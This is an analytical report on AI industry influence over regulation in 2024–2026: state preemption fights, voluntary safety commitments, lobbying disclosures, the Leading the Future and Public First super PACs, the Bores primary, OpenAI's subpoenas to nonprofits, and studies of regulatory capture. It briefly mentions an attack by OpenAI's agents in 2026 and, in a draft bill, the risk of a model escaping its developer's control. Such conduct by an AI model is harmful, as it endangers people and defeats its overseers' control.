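OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its March 2025 submission that preemption of state AI laws "will require an act of Congress", as the National Law Review notes. Congress has so far refused to pass one. In 2025 it rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws after governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers objected, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. During that second attempt, the California Attorney General argued that a federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws.

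The argument that state laws conflict is a reason to replace fifty different standards with a single one. It does not support a moratorium that blocks state laws without setting a standard.

In a draft bill published in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal duties for frontier developers along with a three-year ban on state rules about model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry groups and trade unions also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative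 as written" because it would override so much state law.

OpenAI's Lehane called the draft a "productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Both companies would accept federal preemption of state laws under some conditions, but Anthropic publicly asked for stricter ones.

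### Companies' own safety work as a substitute for law

Developers also say that they already test their models and publish safety policies. This is partly true, but it supports a law as much as it counts against one, because a company that keeps its commitments loses little when they become compulsory, except the freedom to break them later. In his case for SB 53, published by the California State Senate, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary safety commitments and that the bill would write them into law.

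Outside graders have found that companies keep their promises unevenly. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. In a separate tracker of commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The institute campaigns for stricter limits, so it may grade harshly, but a company accused of not testing can respond by publishing its tests. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also happened under the company's own safeguards. The White House accord of September did little to make companies keep their promises, since it has no penalties.

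Self-policing is most defensible where knowledge changes quickly, because a developer can rewrite a test within a week of discovering a new danger, faster than a legislature can act. That supports letting companies choose their methods while an outsider checks the results. California's SB 53 roughly follows the first part of this approach by letting developers choose the methods in their safety frameworks. Legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before passing it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an evaluator.

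Lehane's August letter proposed a subtler substitution, recommending that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements when they sign the EU code or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. Because the letter required only that developers sign, California might have had no remedy against a company that then neglected its agreement. A federal agreement to test models for national security risks also does not cover, for example, whether the company punishes employees who report dangers. Lehane could have met both objections by asking California to accept another regulator's paperwork for matching duties while keeping its own power to enforce them.

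Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how safety techniques can take the place of law. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can avoid the law by arranging its conduct so that the rule no longer applies, or it can get the rule changed in its favour. Wu's main examples were file-sharing software for avoidance and lobbying for change. Yew and Judge argue that in AI, technology can also be used to change the law.

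Their account of evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities, has four steps:

1. A company promises stronger safeguards if a test shows that its model has reached a certain capability.
2. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to trigger those promises.
3. It tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young for detailed binding rules.
4. It supports government institutes and academic research to improve the tests, and their involvement makes the voluntary promises look more credible.

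Yew and Judge quote Amodei's response to SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also used the word "nascency" in 2023. This argument makes improving the science the main task of policy and delays binding law.

The second and third steps are compatible. A rough test may justify extra caution inside a company and still be too unreliable to justify a fine. A company is inconsistent only if it uses its tests to assure the public that a model is safe and then tells lawmakers that nobody can test reliably. Lawmakers can also allow for immature science and still pass a law. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026 but delayed its start until 2028, which gives evaluators time to prepare.

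Open models are a clearer case of a practice that won an exemption. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final act includes an exemption, with exceptions for high-risk uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exemptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another can make human oversight seem unnecessary. They cite European Parliament documents that say one such method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, "ensures" that a model follows its rules, although no training method does.

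Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques offer no protection. Their evidence is mostly company statements and the rules that followed, so it shows how companies can use safety work to argue against laws, but not how many lawmakers this persuaded. Anthropic's later history does not fit their pattern neatly, because by June 2026 Amodei was asking for compulsory evaluation even though the science was still immature.

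### Supporting regulation and weakening the bill

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). AI companies have a more mixed record on particular bills.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed prescriptive rules; later judged the benefits likely to exceed the costs | Warned of harm to the industry's growth | Vetoed |
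| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it late in the session | Did not publicly oppose it; asked that other agreements count as compliance | Signed without compulsory audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Backed it | Pressed for alignment with California | Signed without compulsory evaluations |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Backed it | Endorsed it | Signed with compulsory audits |
| Massachusetts evaluation proposal (2026) | Backed it | At odds with Anthropic over it | Proposal in July |
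| Obernolte–Trahan draft (2026) | Wanted preemption only with a rigorous federal law | Called it a productive step | Not law |

OpenAI has moved towards supporting stricter rules. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has criticised the company, was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the Illinois audits. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company backed four California bills in September 2026, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments. Meanwhile, its president was helping to fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reconciles these positions by arguing that the company cares most about who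 writes the rules. That would explain why it supported audits in one state and resisted a more demanding version in another, but so would a belief that annual audits are enough.

Anthropic has the more consistent public record, which is why a leak in October 2026 damaged it. Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also preempt some state laws.

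The word "imminent" matters most. If a model made it much easier to build a biological weapon but no one was yet planning to build one, officials would struggle to call the danger imminent before release, when blocking the model would do the most good. Anthropic's June framework had required only a significant risk of catastrophe and had called for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Auditors in other industries work on those terms, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Yew and Judge compare such arrangements to those of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

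Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. A statute that lists the only grounds for blocking a model could narrow powers that officials already use, such as the export controls they applied to two Anthropic models in June.

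Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, added that the draft had gone to a few offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted, including the pacing ideas, which were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering a bill as a template shows what a company would settle for. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised a revision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

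Amodei's much stricter principles appeared six weeks later. The company may have drafted the bill badly and then corrected itself, or it may have aimed for something a Republican Congress might pass. It may also ask for more in public than in private. Anthropic did not expect the public to read the draft, which makes it better evidence of the company's negotiating position in October than any essay. The revised bill should show whether the November principles are included in the legal text.

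### The capture charge as an argument against rules

Opponents of a rule can also attack the companies that support it. David Sacks has done this repeatedly, and a leaked draft of Trump's executive order blamed laws such as California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". People who make this argument infer from a large developer's support for a rule that the developer would profit from it, and conclude that the government should not make the rule.

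The inference about profit is especially doubtful for SB 53, because it exempts smaller competitors. Even where the inference is correct, the conclusion does not follow, since lawmakers can often fix a rule that favours large companies.

Having no rule also benefits particular companies, including chipmakers and investors in startups. A critic who distrusts Anthropic's support for a law because the company might profit has equal reason to be wary when Nvidia or Andreessen Horowitz opposes limits. The charge of regulatory capture persuades people who already distrust big companies, so it is useful to other big companies. Some researchers also apply the term to arguments against regulation. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists the claim that regulation stifles innovation among the most common forms of capture it found in news coverage.

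The charge of regulatory capture can still be true. Some people who make it have no model to sell, and it would be fair against a rule written around one company's products. An outsider can ask a critic which version of the rule would not be capture. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs implies a version with a revenue exemption, which would spare most small developers. A critic who still opposes the rule after lawmakers add that exemption must have another objection and should defend it.

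### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) criticizes AI companies' warnings of catastrophe in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. He compares the companies with cigarette makers. From 1953, tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

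His main evidence is a sequence of events. US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. By September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's warning of extinction and praising voluntary rules in the US. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

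The sequence could reflect a deliberate distraction, but a simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed executives and politicians at the same time. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they planned it in secret. He also overstates the contrast with tobacco, because developers who told lawmakers that the science of evaluation was "nascent" were asking for more research too.

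Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

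Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

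As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
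| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and the p-values here are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Only one effect, an increase in concern, clearly passes the usual cutoff of 0.05. The fall in perceived impact in the second study just misses the cutoff and is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

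The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about lawmakers. Participants can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a legislator may meet the same lobbyists for years. The ratings also don't show whether a frightened politician defers more to the companies, which is the other half of Kayser-Bril's argument.

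Legislation provides some further evidence. US frontier laws define catastrophe narrowly, by deaths and damage, while the EU's rules for the same models also cover violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. Supporters of the distraction claim could reasonably cite that difference. But American states have addressed present harms in other legislation. The four California bills that OpenAI backed in September 2026 included protections for children who use companion chatbots as well as safety assessments for advanced models. A proper test would track individual lawmakers and compare how much time they gave to present harms before and after they heard the warnings.

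## Lobbying, campaign spending and legal pressure on critics

Companies also pay to get their arguments in front of lawmakers. They hire lobbyists, join trade associations, give to campaign groups, buy advertisements, and fund research and advocacy. US law requires some of this spending to be disclosed within days but lets companies keep some of it secret indefinitely.

### What companies have to disclose

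| Channel | What federal law makes public | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Spending each quarter, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects, and which chambers or agencies they contacted | Which officials they met, and whether the company wanted a bill to pass |
| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying reports | How much each member paid and what it asked for |
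| Super PACs | Donors, and spending for or against each candidate | The original source, if the donor is a group that keeps its own donors secret |
| Advertising | The sponsor and cost of ads that urge a vote for or against a federal candidate | Most spending on ads about an issue that name no candidate |
| Grants to research and advocacy groups | The recipient's yearly tax return, usually without donors' names | The donor, the amount and any conditions |

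Gaps in lobbying disclosure matter most when a company's private position differs from its public one. In 2026, Anthropic showed congressional offices a weak draft bill that its lobbying reports would not have revealed, and the public learned about it from a leak. A trade association can hide more, because it can oppose a bill while its members say nothing.

Election spending is easier to follow. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, it must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. For example, the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from Digital Freedom Fund, a cryptocurrency super PAC, lists almost $3 million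 of direct mail in Ohio's Senate race, the two candidates concerned, and the Florida company that received the money.

But the named donor is not always the original one. Non-profit "social welfare" organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, can give to super PACs without naming their own donors. Similarly, if the named recipient is a corporation that passes the money on, the filing does not show who finally received it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the largest AI network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

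Grants are the hardest to trace. A private foundation must list the grants it makes, but when a company gives directly to a think tank, usually neither has to disclose the gift. Readers of a policy paper often have to rely on its authors to say who paid for it.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compiled the figure from the companies' disclosures for *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The total was 23% higher than in the previous quarter and 61% higher than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

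The companies had many issues to lobby on. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, and the quarter included the attack by OpenAI's agents, the dispute over Chinese open-weight models and the White House accord. The increase shows that the companies thought more was at stake in Washington, but not which policies they supported. The combined figure includes companies with opposing aims, since Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wants looser ones.

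The figure also leaves out Meta, Google, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. Adding their lobbying totals would not measure AI lobbying accurately, because the three technology companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy, antitrust and government contracts, and each quarterly report gives a single total for all subjects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are easier to interpret because AI is nearly their whole business.

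Groups that favoured stricter AI rules spent heavily in the 2026 elections, as did groups that opposed them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was not true of those elections.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks dominated AI-related political spending in the midterm elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First started months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

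| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna: $125 million | Anthropic: $40 million; Dario Amodei: $1 million |
| Group that receives the largest gifts | A super PAC, which must name its donors | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), which need not |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
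| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Most of these funding figures come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The side that campaigns for more transparency from AI developers has the less transparent structure. Public First Action did not have to disclose Anthropic's gift, which became public because Anthropic announced it.

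Anthropic stipulated that the money it gave Public First Action could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The group gave about $24 million to the network's three super PACs. The condition probably matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic's money paid for the group's staff and policy campaigns, other donors' money was free for elections. Outsiders cannot check how much difference this made, because the group doesn't have to name the other donors.

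OpenAI itself is not among Leading the Future's main known donors. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so the network is better evidence of Brockman's priorities than of OpenAI's policy. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

By early November, AI super PACs had spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future had raised more money but did not dominate spending. By late June, groups that favoured stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

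Both networks then limited their spending in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterward. Members of the new Congress will vote on AI laws knowing that this money is available for the next campaign.

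### What the advertisements said

Voters often could not have known that AI was the reason for the networks' ads. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. One ad paid for with Leading the Future's money praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

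The networks had done the same in the Illinois primaries in March. Fortune (2026) reported that the ads there only occasionally referred to the industries that paid for them and mostly featured promises to fight the Trump administration.

These choices suggest that the networks care more about AI policy than about which party wins, and that they did not expect AI to win many votes. They had some reason to expect this. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but a survey by Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters. A candidate who wins with such ads has no mandate on AI, because voters chose on other grounds, but does know who paid for the ads.

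### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, where Jerrold Nadler was retiring. In November 2025, Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Weigel (2025) writes in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at the time. Piper (2026) writes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores gained support after the attacks began.

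Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Estimates of the combined total range from $21 million to $27 million, depending partly on which allied groups each source counts. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million is 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. It is also more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

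Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. In the victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future's target lost, but its spending may not be the reason. Observers already expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had contributed $10 million to help. Nobody knows how many votes Bores would have received if neither network had spent anything. The attacks may have reduced or increased Bores's vote, and Public First's money may have made up for the damage or been wasted. The race does show that the side with more AI money can lose, and that defeating someone who wrote an AI law does not necessarily keep a supporter of such laws out of Congress.

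The networks may have been trying to influence other politicians more than Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that campaigns like these are partly about "sending a signal". Leading the Future warns legislators that it will attack them if they regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend them. As an industry representative, Kovacevich has an interest in how people see the result. In an article reposted by Encode, which helped draft SB 53, he accused supporters of AI regulation of trying to spin an embarrassing defeat.

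This kind of deterrence is hard to detect because no filing would show that a legislator in another state decided not to introduce a bill after watching the attacks on Bores. The warning may also have backfired. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) similarly found that industry groups had made the technology more visible to voters. Anyone who claims that the money frightened lawmakers should be able to point to bills that sponsors later dropped or weakened.

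### Results and win rates

AI groups also did poorly in competitive general-election races. The table combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost |
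| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques won the primary but lost the seat |
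| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The Democrat won each of the first five races, whichever network was on the Democrat's side, and Ricketts's main challenger in Nebraska was an independent. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats also won control of Congress and that voter opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Party therefore explains these results better than AI money. In South Carolina, the money may even have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, used it to mock her as "Data Center Darline".

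The largest party-aligned groups show the same pattern on a much bigger scale. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) finds that 3% of spending by SLF PAC, which supports Republican Senate candidates, backed winners, compared with 100% for WinSenate, which supports Democrats. This gap is surely too large to reflect only how persuasive each group's ads were.

A group can also improve its win rate by choosing easy races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors took as a model, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The win rate is therefore weak evidence of the group's power over voters, though the strategy may still make sense because small contributions to near-certain winners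 can buy goodwill.

Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of money from donors' tendency to back likely winners. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) compares repeat contests between the same two candidates, whose appeal stays roughly constant while their spending changes. It finds that spending had an extremely small effect on the vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

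Persuasion seems to work better in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party, so the AI networks had a sensible reason to spend most of their money there. But neither study covers a race like the one in Manhattan, where both sides spent millions and the spending became an issue.

Spending is better evidence of what donors want than of what they achieved. The networks' concentration on one assemblyman shows how strongly both sides felt about state laws on frontier models. The amounts are weaker evidence of sincerity, because they are small next to the financial stakes. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million before the midterms, and values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.004% of that valuation. A company could easily spend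 that much for commercial reasons, for safety reasons or for both.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. It issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor and had sued over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. At least seven non-profits said they had received such subpoenas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, but the other six had no part in the case.

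Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling the full story, to avoid distracting from the bill. In his account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The Decoder reports that he believes OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said Musk did not fund Encode, was not behind SB 53 and had never spoken to the group.

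*OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. He said Encode had involved itself in the case by filing its brief, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who paid for their campaigns. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told the San Francisco Standard that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

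OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for some of the requests. A party to a lawsuit may seek documents from outsiders, and proof that Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against the restructuring might have helped OpenAI in court. Encode's brief also gave OpenAI a particular reason to ask about Encode's funding.

It is harder to see why the case required Encode's communications about SB 53. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that the subpoena asked for all documents and communications about the bill or its "potential impact on OpenAI". The bill dealt with transparency and whistleblowers, not OpenAI's corporate structure. If OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill, it could have asked only for communications with Musk or his companies. The broader request would have shown OpenAI whom its opponents were talking to while the legislature was still considering the bill.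 This supports Calvin's account more than Kwon's, though it does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

The subpoena also burdened Encode far more than OpenAI. Encode had three staff, and free legal help saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, while a subpoena costs a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing. Encode kept campaigning, and SB 53 became law. Other small groups may have decided to say less about OpenAI, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

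OpenAI was right that the public should know who funds its critics. Encode and similar groups can be as secretive about their donors as Public First Action, and a competitor could use them to attack a rival. The groups could address much of this suspicion by publishing their donors' names. But OpenAI's subpoena went much further than donors and also demanded a small group's private discussions about a bill that would regulate the company.

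## What studies of industry influence have measured

Disclosure reports show part of what companies spend on influencing policy, but not what that spending achieves. Researchers have looked for other evidence by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles and Senate testimony, and analysing public comments to federal agencies. They have learned a good deal about how companies try to influence AI rules, but proving that a company changed a rule is much harder.

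### What policy experts said in early 2024

Because much lobbying happens in private, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with people likely to have seen it. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy, asked for any others, and then asked which mattered most for general-purpose AI.

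| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
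| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of regulators or standards bodies | 1 |
| Private threats | Warning officials of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

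Experts said that companies set the agenda, for example, by warning policymakers about an arms race with China and by publishing safety policies that might become the model for later rules. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The experts disagreed about whether the movement of staff between government and companies was already a serious problem.

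Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Some also worried that rules would favour certain goals and neglect others. Only three discussed whether companies might use regulation against competitors, the danger David Sacks stresses, and two of the three doubted that companies were doing so. One of these two reasoned that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products. That is no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic, so experts might answer differently today.

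Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. But policy counts as captured only if it harms the public interest, and the experts named 14 different goals that regulation might serve, so people who disagree about the goals will also disagree about which rules are captured.

Wei and colleagues mainly suggest ways to make governments less dependent on companies for knowledge, including more technical staff in government, public computing infrastructure, and non-industry research funding. Outside groups would get a say before officials write a first draft, when the main choices are still open. Watchdogs and independent reviewers would check the rules, and ethics offices would scrutinize officials who leave for AI companies more closely. Most of the experts doubted that transparency requirements would be enough.

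The interviews are useful mainly as a baseline, because they took place before any US state had passed a frontier AI law. Only four experts named donations as an important channel, for example, but the industry's largest political network launched about a year and a half later. The sample was small, partly recruited through personal referrals, and included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many experts recognised a channel, so even one that they all recognised may have little effect.

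### Capture mechanisms in the news

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the same kinds of activity in 100 news articles. It sorted them into 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions.
- Conflicting involvement, as when an official owns part of a company or goes to work for one.
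- Market influence, as when a dominant company sets the standards for everyone.
- Elusion of law, which covers ignoring existing laws, misinterpreting them and retaliating against whistleblowers.
- Epistemic and discourse influence, which covers sponsored research, publicity campaigns, exaggerated claims for AI and the playing down of risks.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built up in a private discussion forum. They found the other 75 by searching Google News for coverage around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles, filtered these by the words in their titles, removed those they judged irrelevant, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

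The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common categories were discourse influence and elusion of law. About half the articles also contained a narrative that, in the researchers' view, served to justify capture. The most frequent narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race.

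The two sets of articles gave quite different results:

| Found in the article | Researchers' collection (25 articles) | Reuters sample (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% |

The Reuters sample is a better guide to ordinary news coverage than the researchers' own collection, which they chose because it dealt with regulation and capture. But news coverage is a poor guide to lobbying. Lobbying appeared in only about two of the 75 Reuters articles, probably because reporters seldom learn of private meetings, whereas advocacy came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

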